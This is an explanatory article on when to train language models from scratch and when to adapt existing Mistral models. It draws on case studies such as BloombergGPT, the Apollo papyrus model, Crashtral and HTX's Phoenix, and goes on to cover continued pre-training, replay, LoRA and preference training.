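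Bloomberg has one of the world's largest financial archives, but it had to go to the open web for most of the financial half of its training data. Financial web pages made up 298 billion of that half's 363 billion tokens, while news and other material written by Bloomberg supplied about 5 billion, or 0.7% of the whole mixture. The researchers chose and dated the web pages carefully, and that selection was an asset.

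When it appeared, BloombergGPT beat open models of similar size on financial tasks, but it did much less well against OpenAI's general models. Later in 2023, Li and colleagues at Queen's University and J.P. Morgan compared published results for BloombergGPT with their own tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4. On questions requiring several steps of arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly, ChatGPT 60% and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT kept a small lead in identifying the names of people, places and organisations in financial documents.

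This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of domain data, because OpenAI had almost certainly used far more computation for GPT-4, and its models had post-training for following instructions, which BloombergGPT lacked. But a company can buy the general model with those advantages included, and in this case the general model was better at most of the work within months. It did better without OpenAI having access to Bloomberg's archive, which suggests that the tasks depended more on reading and arithmetic than on proprietary facts. A test about the private language of a press might turn out differently, because general training wouldn't supply its syntax.

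Later models trained from scratch for one domain have mostly been smaller and narrower. In 2025 JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, released Mellum, a model with 4 billion weights that does little except complete code. JetBrains trained it from random weights on more than 4 trillion tokens, using 256 GPUs for about 20 days. Mellum is a good example of when this approach works, because it has one task, is small enough to respond while the programmer is typing, and has millions of users to spread the cost over. JetBrains could start from scratch because it could train mainly on openly licensed public code, and the public has written trillions of tokens of code. Hardly any company has close to that much internal documentation.

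### Damaged manuscripts

Starting from random weights should make more sense when the data looks so little like ordinary text that an existing language model would be of little help. Salamanca's example of the ancient manuscripts seems to fit this description. She told VentureBeat that the available models failed because "they've never seen the data". The manuscripts were poorly digitized and contained unusual characters.

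Apollo, a model for Ancient Greek that Mistral is developing with the Austrian Academy of Sciences and Reply, closely fits this description, but the match is an inference because Salamanca did not name the institution. According to the academy's *Decoding Antiquity*, the project began in October 2025, five months before Forge launched. There are sensible reasons to train such a model from scratch. Modern text mentions things that are foreign to a second-century papyrus, such as telephones and political parties, and a tokenizer built for English can break accented Greek letters into fragments.

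Mistral and the Academy nevertheless started with an existing model, fine-tuning Mistral Small, which has 24 billion weights (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, *Apollo Restore*, 2026). The choice is easy to understand given the size of the corpus. In a customer story that calls Apollo "the first of its kind" and doesn't mention Mistral Small, Mistral (2026) puts it at 600 million words of historical Greek. At three tokens per word, that would be 1.8 billion tokens, enough by the Chinchilla ratio for a model of 90 million weights. Anna Dolganov, the papyrologist who leads the project, acknowledged in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AI cracks the code of papyrus* (2026) that the dataset is limited "from an LLM perspective". The team had already enlarged it by adding automatically transcribed texts and including a formal register of Greek that writers used until 1900 (Dolganov and Smith,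 *Apollo*, 2026).

The team changed the training task but not the loss formula. Next-token prediction normally uses only the text before a gap, but a scholar restoring a papyrus can also read what comes after it. In "fill-in-the-middle" training, the program cuts a span out of a passage and moves it to the end, so that the text from both sides comes first. The model then predicts the span one token at a time.

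For gaps of up to ten characters, the correct restoration was among Apollo's first twenty suggestions 80.6% of the time in documentary papyri, 54.6% in literary papyri and 61.0% in stone inscriptions. These rates are 1.4 to 2.6 times those of the strongest earlier models, according to McGovern and colleagues. Apollo also improved the published reading of a scroll carbonised by the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. Editors produced that reading after the team had compiled the training data, so the model can't have memorised it.

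Specialised models built for this work have also done well. *Instruction-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Text Restoration of Ancient Greek Papyri* (2024) reports that one by Assael and colleagues, made for Greek inscriptions, got 61.8% of restorations right with its first suggestion. Apollo got 61.0% with twenty suggestions, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the test sets were different and Apollo doesn't need to be given the length of the gap. Apollo's results show that fine-tuning can cope with a language very far from ordinary web text, but not how a modern model built from scratch on the same 600 million words would compare.

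### Time series and car crashes

Measurements and simulations differ much more from ordinary text. Temperature readings from a pump contain no grammar, and training on next-word prediction does little to help a model predict how steel folds. For this kind of data, Mistral trained new models itself, and it offers Forge as a way for customers to fine-tune them.

Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (15 October 2026) presents four forecasting models with between 5 million and 209 million weights. They take a series of past values, such as a plant's sensor readings, and predict a range of future ones. The largest came first among pre-trained models on three public benchmarks, all using data outside its training set. On an ordinary server processor, it takes 140 milliseconds to forecast a day ahead from three weeks of readings. Models like these are tiny compared with language models, and a company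 could afford to train one from random weights.

Data is also less of an obstacle. Timestral's pre-training used synthetic series, which a program can typically generate without limit by adding up trends, cycles and noise. Such series don't contain a language model's factual errors, but they help only if real measurements behave similarly.

Yet the results are evidence against having each customer train a model from scratch. Training a separate model on every dataset was already common in forecasting, and Mistral argues that what those models learned did not carry over to new domains. Timestral learns from many kinds of time series, so it can make forecasts for a machine with hardly any history. A customer with a long history can then fine-tune it through Forge. Timestral would be a reasonable choice for the manufacturer's pressure sensors, and it would not need any of the million documents.

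Crashtral, which Mistral announced on 3 December 2026, follows the same pattern with far more expensive data. It takes the speed of the impact and a mesh, a digital model of a car made of millions of connected points, and predicts the position of each point and the stress in the metal at a chosen moment of the crash. To make the mesh manageable, the software groups neighbouring pieces, called elements, into patches and treats each patch as a token, with further tokens for whole parts and for the welds and bolts that connect them. This turns about a million elements into roughly 10,000 tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*).

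The largest version has 1.5 billion weights. The 40,000 simulations of eight vehicles in its training data came from a collection of 55,000, which took some 12 million processor core-hours to produce, or around 220 per simulation. A carmaker can always get more data by running its simulator again, whereas the press manufacturer can't create twenty more years of fault reports. But computing time is scarce, and the most detailed simulations occupy hundreds or thousands of cores for up to a day.

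This is why the 18-fold reduction in data on a finer mesh matters so much. If a model trained from scratch needed 180 simulations at 5,000 core-hours each, an adapted Crashtral would need 10, saving the carmaker 850,000 core-hours.

Eighteen is the most favourable figure, however. Faisal (2026) reports in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* that Crashtral needed 44 simulations for an unfamiliar truck, while a model for that vehicle alone needed 108, about two and a half times as many. Some customer data was still essential. Razzaq reports that Crashtral's predictions were off by 106.2 millimetres on a pickup absent from its training data, and that fine-tuning on 100 simulations reduced the error to 16.9 millimetres. All the training crashes were head-on impacts with a rigid wall at 56 kilometres an hour, so a carmaker interested in side impacts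 would get less from the existing weights and might have to supply many more simulations.

Research outside Mistral supports the smaller figures. In *SimpFlow*, Li and Xiao (2026) pre-trained a model of airflow and water flow on about 9,000 shapes, using simplified physics that ignores friction in the fluid and takes a fraction of a second to compute. They then fine-tuned it on small sets of accurate simulations. The fine-tuned model beat training from scratch in all 24 combinations of task and data size, and needed 35% to 68% fewer accurate simulations to reach the same error. They ran each experiment only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an advantage in all 24 cases is unlikely to be luck. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich use the same sequence for aircraft design, with about 30,000 examples for pre-training and a few hundred for each new task.

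Starting from scratch therefore makes the most sense in a field where nobody has yet trained a suitable general model. Johannes Brandstetter, who leads Mistral's work on AI for engineering, expects such fields to remain. He cautioned that one model may not serve many branches of engineering, so a model for car crashes may be of little use in chip design (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*). A chipmaker with many simulations might have to start from random weights, as Mistral did for cars.

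A few companies also produce enough data to choose between training from scratch and fine-tuning. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, BMW runs thousands of virtual crashes every week and has kept more than a petabyte of results. It is developing a specialised crash model with Mistral. At 2,000 simulations a week, BMW would match the size of Crashtral's training set in 20 weeks. It is less clear whether BMW's own cars vary enough to teach a model as much as Crashtral's eight different vehicles did, but BMW could find out by training both ways on part of its archive.

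## What does it mean to build on an existing Mistral model?

The press manufacturer's billion tokens are much more useful for training an existing model than for training one from scratch, because they only have to add what the existing model lacks. Continued pre-training is the usual method when the text is raw documents rather than prepared examples.

### Continued pre-training step by step

The manufacturer first picks a checkpoint. Developers usually save a base checkpoint at the end of pre-training and a finished model after post-training. The base checkpoint is the better starting point, because more next-token training on manuals would weaken the habits that the finished model learned in post-training. Outsiders can't always get a base checkpoint. For example, the downloadable Large 4 weights include three extra weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview, according to *Mistral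 releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). HTX had more choice as Mistral's partner, and started Phoenix from the base checkpoint of Medium 3.1, a model that Mistral sold as a hosted service without publishing the weights.

Next, the engineers clean the archive, much as they would for training from scratch, and mix it with general text. Suppose they use the archive twice, for a total of 2 billion tokens, and add 2 billion tokens of general text. They keep the base model's tokenizer, even if it splits the private language awkwardly.

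The third step is to restart the learning rate. In most pre-training runs, the rate rises briefly, then falls to a small fraction of its peak. At that final rate, the model would learn the archive slowly. A higher rate speeds up learning but also overwrites more of what the model knew. In 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues recommended raising the rate again and then lowering it as in the original run, while Parmar and colleagues at Nvidia got their best results by starting at the original run's final rate and lowering it further. The manufacturer would have to compare the two approaches in short trial runs.

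Training then proceeds as in the original run, with the same next-token loss. The engineers keep some company documents and some general text out of training, and track the loss on each set. If the loss on company documents has stopped falling while the loss on general text is still rising, further training only makes the model worse.

Like any model fresh from pre-training, the result is poor at answering questions, so the manufacturer has to repeat post-training. There is a shortcut for developers who have both the base checkpoint and the finished model:

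new weights = continued weights + (finished weights − base weights)

The difference in brackets is the change that post-training made to the weights, and the developer adds it to the newly trained weights. Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that this could enable Llama 2 models that had learned Chinese through continued pre-training to follow instructions. The method works less well the further the new training has moved the weights, so the result is better used as a starting point than as a final model.

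### Forgetting and replay

Catastrophic forgetting happens because training corrects only the errors a model makes on the training text. In general text, "press" often comes before "conference" or "release", but in the manufacturer's archive it comes before "brake" or "frame". Training on each manual slightly lowers the probability of "conference" after "press", and if the archive is the only training text, nothing raises it again. The same happens to thousands of other patterns, including ones that matter for reasoning and grammar.

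Replay means mixing some general text back in, ideally text from the original training data. If r is the share of general text, the training program now reduces

L = (1 − r) × L(company) + r × L(general)

When r is zero, the model can get arbitrarily worse at general text without affecting L. When r is above zero, an adjustment that improves the model on manuals but makes it worse on news articles adds to L through the news articles, so training favours adjustments that work for both. The model can learn to use the surrounding words to tell whether a word refers to a machine or a newspaper.

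A small amount of replay can prevent much of the forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of mainly English text, then on 200 billion tokens of German. Without replay, its loss on the English text rose from about 2.2 to about 3.6. When 5% of the tokens in the second run came from the old data, the English loss ended at about 2.6, and when 25% did, it ended at about 2.3. Using 25% replay raised the final German loss only slightly, from 1.11 to 1.16. When the second dataset was also English, 5% replay was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. The manufacturer's case probably lies between these two, since its manuals are in ordinary English but its code is not.

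Replay works best when the general text resembles what the model originally learned from, which an outsider may not know. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists the collection of Small 4's training data as undisclosed. A company working alone would use a public dataset such as FineWeb and hope it was similar enough. HTX could include a portion of the original pre-training data. Access to that data may be worth more to a customer than any single feature of the Forge software, but Mistral doesn't say whether every Forge customer gets it.

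### Small 4, Medium 3.5 and Large 4

Besides the small dense models of the Mistral 3 family, three large general-purpose Mistral models were obvious candidates for a base model by late 2026. Their licences differ more than you might expect from a single company.

Small 4, released in March 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 119 billion weights, about 6 billion of which are active for each token. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets the manufacturer train it further and use or sell the result with few conditions.

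**Medium 3.5** is a dense model with 128 billion weights. Mistral released it under a modified MIT licence with "exceptions for companies with large revenue". The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code into one* describes this as a break with the Apache licence of Small 4 and Large 3. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* for Devstral 2, an earlier coding model, withdraws all rights from companies with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month. If the same limit applies to Medium 3.5, a manufacturer with more than $240 million in annual sales would need a separate agreement with Mistral.

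**Large 4** is the trillion-weight MoE model. It has 49 billion active weights, though some articles say 52 billion because they also count the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. Mistral released the weights on 29 October 2026 under a custom licence that expressly allows further training and commercial use, but companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate licence for any commercial use (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). The manufacturer could build a fault-diagnosis feature into its presses, because the licence exempts products that confine the model to fixed functions. It would need Mistral's permission to offer its customers an open interface to the same model. Cornelißen points out that the licence is vague about products in which users can write their own prompts freely. Even so, a large manufacturer that uses the model internally may have more freedom with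 Large 4 than with the smaller Medium 3.5.

Mistral has not published a list of the models that Forge can train. Reporters named Small 4 among them at the launch, and Phoenix is an example with Medium 3.1. The evidence for Large 4 is less direct. Mistral built it with "the same training, customization, and RL environment" that it offers through Forge, so the software can clearly handle a model of that size, but this does not show that customers can train it. In Mistral's release announcement, the American consulting firm Booz Allen says that Mistral's support for customization lets the firm tailor Large 4 to its needs, but it does not mention Forge. There is no comparable statement about Medium 3.5 specifically, although Mistral advertises Forge for its open-weight models in general. A customer who wants to train Large 4 or Medium 3.5 should get written confirmation that Forge supports it.

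### What a mixture-of-experts base costs to train

Small 4 does about as much work per token as a dense model with 6 billion weights, which would take up 12 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. But Small 4 takes up 238 gigabytes, because any token may use any expert.

Training needs several times more memory. A common setup stores about 16 bytes per weight: the weight itself, its latest correction, a more precise copy, and two running averages that steady the adjustments. For Small 4 that comes to 1.9 terabytes, the full memory of 24 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the computation's intermediate results. The manufacturer would probably want at least 32 GPUs.

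The computing time is surprisingly small. By the rule of 6 operations per active weight per token, training Small 4 on 2 billion company tokens and 2 billion general ones takes

6 × 6 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations

At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is 100 GPU-hours, or a little over three hours on 32 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run costs $300. The true figure would be higher because GPUs spend time passing tokens to experts on other GPUs, but even at a third of the speed, the run would finish overnight and cost $900. Half of the cost is for replay, so a company would save little by leaving out general text. Trial runs, data cleaning and post-training will cost far more.

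| | Small 4 | Medium 3.5 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 119 billion | 128 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active per token | about 6 billion | 128 billion | 49 billion |
| Memory for the weights at 16 bits | 238 GB | 256 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Memory for training at 16 bytes per weight | 1.9 TB | 2.0 TB | 16 TB |
| GPU-hours for 4 billion tokens | 100 | 2,130 | 820 |

Large 4 needs less than half as much computation as Medium 3.5 for the same text, but the manufacturer would need about 200 GPUs just to hold it in memory during training. Medium 3.5 fits on nearly the same hardware as Small 4 but takes 21 times as long to train.

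Experts also complicate training. The routing component learned to distribute ordinary text, so it may send most of the private language to a handful of experts. The GPUs that hold those experts then become a bottleneck, while the other experts learn little. To prevent this, developers often add to the loss a small penalty for uneven routing. The average expert in Small 4 also processes less than 5% of the tokens, so a run on 4 billion tokens gives it fewer than 200 million.

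### Lacroix's argument for customizing small models

Lacroix told TechCrunch at the launch that Mistral lets customers choose what a small model emphasizes and drops because small models can't be as good as large ones on every topic. He was in effect presenting some forgetting as a reasonable trade-off.

There is good evidence that small models have limited room for facts. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated that a thoroughly trained model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 3 billion weights could hold about 750 megabytes of facts. If the manufacturer wanted a model of this size to run on a technician's laptop, it might give up knowledge of pop lyrics and tax law to make room for fault codes. It could make that choice partly through the replay text, since replay mostly protects the topics and languages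 it contains.

The words "emphasize" and "drop" make the choice sound more precise than it is. Nobody can delete Korean from a model in exchange for a known gain on fault codes. Leaving Korean out of the replay text may also weaken abilities that the engineers wanted to keep, which they would discover by running their regression suite.

The argument is also weaker for Small 4, which uses only a small number of its 119 billion weights at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li found that an MoE model keeps most of the storage capacity of its total weights, so Small 4 should have room for the manufacturer's facts without losing existing ones. If a model of that size gets worse at tax law, the likelier cause is too high a learning rate or too little replay.

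### How HTX and Mistral trained Phoenix

Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium is a much larger example. HTX unveiled it in April 2026 for Singapore's police, prisons, civil defence force and other public safety agencies. Its predecessor, Phoenix 1.0 Small, has 24 billion weights and was also made by continuing to train a Mistral model. HTX runs its systems on air-gapped computers, which have no internet connection, and wanted a model that could answer questions about Singapore's laws and institutions without searching the web.

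Mistral's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026) credits Forge with the training and dates the start of the partnership to March 2025, a year before Mistral launched Forge. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (Ray, Jawad, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does not mention Forge. HTX probably used tools that later became part of the product, as DSO did. It also had a lot of help, since 8 of the core contributors were from Mistral and 19 from HTX. Phoenix is therefore better evidence of what Mistral's methods and scientists can do together than of what a customer can do alone with the software.

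The team started with Medium 3.1, a dense model with 123 billion weights, and trained it on 1 trillion tokens in passages of 4,096 tokens. By the usual rule, this took 7.4 × 10²³ operations, more than four times as many as Bloomberg used to train BloombergGPT from scratch and about 5,000 times as many as the manufacturer's run. Continued pre-training takes less computation than training a comparable model from scratch, but it can still take a lot.

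Less than half of the text was about Singapore's laws. About 53% of the tokens were multilingual, covering 12 languages with extra weight on Southeast Asian ones, and the mixture also included documents with images. The team favoured sources that Medium 3.1 had not seen. By default, the model went through each source about once, but the team repeated Singapore's legislation up to four times and some highly specialised collections more often, and cut back on general web pages. It also removed duplicates, filtered for quality and deleted passages that overlapped with its Singapore tests. The team included part of the original pre-training data as replay, but Ray and colleagues don't give its share.

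After this stage, the team averaged the weights of several late checkpoints instead of using the last one, which smooths out random differences between them. They then trained the model on another 250 billion tokens to handle inputs of up to 131,072 tokens, using long documents with short ones as replay.

Three rounds of post-training followed:

- Instruction tuning used 16 billion tokens, about a tenth of them replay. The model also learned to imitate the larger Mistral Large 3.
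- Domain training used 22 billion tokens about Singapore's culture, policies and laws, again with general replay.
- Preference training used 5 billion tokens, and the team stopped it early when the scores levelled off.

For domain training, local annotators rewrote generic image captions, changing "Fire Engine" to "Electric Pump Ladder" and "Playground" to "Toa Payoh Dragon Playground". For the text, large language models wrote questions and answers from verified public documents, and a filter discarded answers that departed from the source. The manufacturer might produce this kind of synthetic data from its manuals, with a check against the original document.

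### What Phoenix learned about Singapore

HTX wrote four tests for the model, covering images of Singapore, the work of its 16 ministries, its laws, and the vocabulary of the Home Team, Singapore's name for its public safety agencies. The models had to answer without looking anything up.

| Test | Phoenix before domain training | Phoenix | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore images | 72.1% | 75.1% | 67.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
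| Government and policy | 83.7% | 92.7% | 80.1% (Qwen 3.5) |
| Law | 76.7% | 86.4% | 61.4% (Qwen 3.5) |
| Home Team vocabulary | 85.0% | 90.8% | 88.9% (Nemotron 3 Super) |

Phoenix is clearly ahead on law, where it leads by 25 points, and on government policy. Its margin is smallest on the Home Team's own vocabulary, where Nvidia's Nemotron does slightly better on questions about the police and almost 3 points better on the prison service. The rivals are all open-weight MoE models that use between 5 and 17 billion weights for each token, while Phoenix uses all 123 billion of its weights. Ray and colleagues tested no closed models, so the results don't show how a leading commercial model would do.

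The comparison before and after domain training is the most useful one in the account, because everything else about the model stayed the same. Domain training supplied less than 2% of all the tokens but raised the scores on government and law by 9 and almost 10 points. Part of that gain may come from practice with the format, because the training text included questions and answers based on Singapore's laws and policies, and the law test is built from the same kind of material. Even so, the model got better at answering questions on these subjects, which is what its users will need it to do.

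The contribution of the first trillion tokens is much less clear. Ray and colleagues credit those tokens for Phoenix's good scores before domain training, but they publish no Singapore test scores for Medium 3.1, so the original model may already have done well on those tests. They also report that the gains appeared early in the run and then remained stable. If so, a much shorter run might have produced nearly the same gains, but their account includes no scores from intermediate checkpoints to confirm this.

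Ray and colleagues also tested whether Phoenix could reproduce Singapore's statutes word for word. It scored 0.619 out of 1, well above comparable open models. The score measures how many distinct words the answer shares with the statute and ignores their order, so an answer could score well and still misstate the law. Ray and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can alter what a statute means. Even after a very large training run, the model was not a dependable source of exact text.

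The model's record on admitting ignorance is mixed too. Giam (2026) writes in HTX's *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium* that the model says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. But in the team's test, it declined 73.6% of the questions it could not answer, such as requests for live data, and attempted the rest. It almost never refused a question it should have answered.

Giam reports that by June 2026, staff had put millions of tokens through Phoenix in Teammate, the Home Team's internal chatbot. That is not much for a public agency, but the model had been in service for only about six weeks. Yeo Shun Yi, the project's technical product manager, told Giam that officers should treat its answers as draft assistance, not final decisions.

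### What happened to its general abilities

The team compared Phoenix with Medium 3.1 on general tests after instruction tuning.

| Test | Medium 3.1 | Phoenix after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| The same kind of questions in Indonesian | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 42.9% | 44.8% |
| English-to-Tamil translation (BLEU score) | 27.7 | 36.8 |
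| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| Following detailed instructions (Collie) | 45.8% | 42.2% |

After 1.25 trillion tokens of new training, the model's scores fell little or not at all on most of these tests, and its Tamil improved a great deal. The main exception was visual mathematics, where its score fell by almost 8 points. Ray and colleagues suspect that the mixture of instruction data caused this drop. Preference training later raised the instruction-following score to 47.5%, above the original model's.

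Replay probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much. The team did not publish results from a run without replay, and Phoenix was also learning from Large 3, a stronger model that could have restored abilities lost earlier. The comparison also doesn't cover the finished model, because domain training came after these measurements. For the final version, Ray and colleagues compare general scores only with those of rival models, not with Medium 3.1's.

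Against those rivals, Phoenix has the best results in reading Malay and Tamil, but it does much worse in mathematics and science. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scores 50% against 96% for Qwen 3.5, and on graduate-level science questions 59% against 87%. Giam's description of its reasoning as comparable to leading frontier systems is therefore too generous. The gap probably comes mainly from the base model rather than from forgetting, since HTX built Phoenix on Medium 3.1, an August 2025 model without the long step-by-step reasoning that helps newer models with such problems.

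### The missing comparison with retrieval

HTX and Mistral both cite the air gap as a reason to put knowledge into the weights. The air gap rules out web search, but retrieval can also work without the internet. HTX could store Singapore's statutes and policy documents on a server inside the closed network and have software search them there.

Giam says that working without retrieval makes Phoenix's answers more accurate and reliable, but nobody has published a test of this. A fair test would put the same questions to Medium 3.1 and Phoenix, each with and without the same search over the statutes. HTX has published results only for Phoenix without search. They show that Phoenix answers questions about Singapore better than other open models of roughly its size when none of them use retrieval, but not that it would beat the unmodified Medium 3.1 with a good search engine.

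Having the knowledge in the weights is still useful. An officer may photograph a piece of equipment without knowing its name, which makes it hard to search for. A model that understands Tamil or Singlish can interpret a report that no stored document explains. Ray and colleagues also argue that a model needs accurate knowledge of its own even when it has retrieval. These are reasons to combine training with retrieval, and Phoenix's instruction tuning included practice answering questions from sets of documents.

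A search index would also have been easier to move to a new model. Mistral replaced Medium 3.1 with Medium 3.5 soon after HTX unveiled Phoenix, and ChangeRadar's page *Mistral* dates the old model's deprecation to 22 May 2026. HTX can keep running its own copy, but to benefit from the newer base it would have to repeat the training and pay for the computing again. It could reuse the cleaned text, annotated images and tests, which accounted for much of the original work.

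## What do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change?

Continued pre-training can teach a model to read the press manufacturer's private language, but it doesn't train the model for a particular job. Suppose the manufacturer wants to retire the language and translate its old routines into C++, a widely used programming language. Its engineers have translated five thousand routines by hand, and thirty thousand remain.

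### The usual service

To use an ordinary fine-tuning service, the manufacturer puts the five thousand pairs into a file, with each old routine as an input and the engineers' translation as the desired output. It uploads the file, chooses a base model and perhaps the number of passes over the data, and starts the job. The provider trains the model on its own processors. Some hours later, the manufacturer gets the name of a version that only its account can use. If the base model is closed, the provider keeps the weights.

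Developers can use Tinker, a training interface from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, to train an open model of their choice on labelled data or with reinforcement learning, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Tinker handles the hardware, but its users still need a lot of machine-learning expertise.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same error as pre-training but counts it only on the answer. For an old routine x and an approved translation y, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, give the loss as

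L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum covers only the tokens of the translation, so the model reads the old routine but isn't trained to predict it. HTX and Mistral did the same for Phoenix, counting only the assistant's tokens towards the loss.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a working program. Suppose a translation has 300 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 299 of them but only 0.2 to the correct valve number. The average loss per token is only about 0.015, yet the translated routine will address the wrong valve four times out of five.

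During training, the model always continues from the engineers' correct code, but in use it continues from its own, and an early mistake can lead it into code unlike any of the examples. Researchers call this training off-policy because the text comes from someone other than the model. On-policy training uses the model's own outputs.

Some of the best evidence on company data comes from Baseten, which hosts and trains models for businesses. For *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) did about a thousand training runs on four customers' datasets, using 5,000 examples from each. Lower loss on unseen examples generally went with better scores on the customer's own evaluation when the model and training method stayed the same, but not when comparing different model families. After about two passes over the data, loss on unseen examples rose,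 the quality of the work didn't improve, and the models got worse at following general instructions. New examples kept helping, so the manufacturer's engineers should translate more routines rather than train on the same ones ten times. However, these datasets were unusually clean because Baseten had refined every answer until it passed the customer's evaluation.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

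W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as W contains. In practice, a constant also scales BA. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. The rank limits how complicated the change to W can be.

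LoRA mainly saves memory. By the earlier estimate of 16 bytes per trained weight, full fine-tuning of a model with 24 billion weights takes 384 gigabytes. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 48 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and if the added matrices amount to 1% of the model, training them takes about 4 more. That fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU if the intermediate results are small enough. Computation falls by less, to about two-thirds of what full fine-tuning needs, because the program skips calculating changes to the frozen weights but still passes every token through them and traces the error back.

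The added matrices form a small separate file called an adapter. The manufacturer could train one adapter for translation and another for fault reports, and serve both from a single copy of the base model.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2021) reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) tested it on harder material, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The tests covered both continued pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens and fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples. The table gives the best scores on a programming test and a school mathematics test, with LoRA at rank 256.

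| Training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training, code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pre-training, mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Examples, code | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Examples, mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA fell clearly behind on raw text, even at this high rank. It matched full fine-tuning when trained on examples, but for code this depended heavily on the rank. At rank 16, a common setting, the programming score after four passes was only 35.8%. However, LoRA caused less forgetting. After training on the code examples, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three general tests, while a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%.

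Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) attributes much of this pattern to the adapter's limited capacity. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it was applied to all the layers and used a learning rate about ten times as high. It fell behind when the data held more information than the adapter could store, and sometimes when training used large batches.

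The manufacturer can roughly estimate whether an adapter has enough capacity for its data. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token, so 5,000 translations of 300 tokens each contain about 1.5 million bits. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has some 48 million weights, which could hold nearly 100 million bits at 2 bits per weight. That is ample for the translations, but the whole archive, at a billion tokens, would exceed it about tenfold. These figures overstate what a model needs, since it can learn from text without memorising it, but they explain why LoRA suits prepared examples better than raw archives.

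Later results mostly agree, with a small advantage for full fine-tuning. It did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 of O'Neill and colleagues' matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of its improvement, a difference few companies would notice, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Both Baseten and Thinking Machines Lab sell training services, so they have some interest in cheap training working well. Older claims of a tie may also be unreliable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that researchers in such studies often chose their best checkpoint on the same data they used to report results, and rarely tested whether differences could be due to chance.

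*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both fitted the new task equally well, but that it could forget more at high learning rates.

### Preference training

Two translations can both work while one is much easier to maintain. Engineers can usually say which they prefer, even if they couldn't write a rule for it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on such choices. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

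L = −log σ(β × [log(p(a) / p₀(a)) − log(p(b) / p₀(b))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one, measured relative to the frozen copy.

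At the start, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred translation five times as likely and the rejected one a fifth as likely, the loss drops to 0.55 with β at 0.1, the value that *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used for a Mistral model. But the loss drops by the same amount if the preferred translation becomes half as likely and the rejected one a fiftieth as likely, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes. DPO can therefore make good answers rarer, which is one reason to start with supervised fine-tuning and keep checking the results.

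Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. As the model improves, it stops making the mistakes in those pairs and may develop new ones that they don't cover. Online Direct Preference Optimization (ODPO), which Forge also includes, creates new pairs during training. *Ministral 3* (2026), an account of how Mistral trained its small models, describes the procedure. For each prompt, the current model writes two answers, and a second model, the pairwise reward model, estimates the probability q that the first is better. Training then uses both possible verdicts, weighted by that probability:

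L = q × L(first preferred) + (1 − q) × L(second preferred)

A nearly even preference therefore has little influence. In this simple form, the loss is lowest when β times the bracketed term equals log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0.2 when q is 0.55 and 2.9 when q is 0.95.

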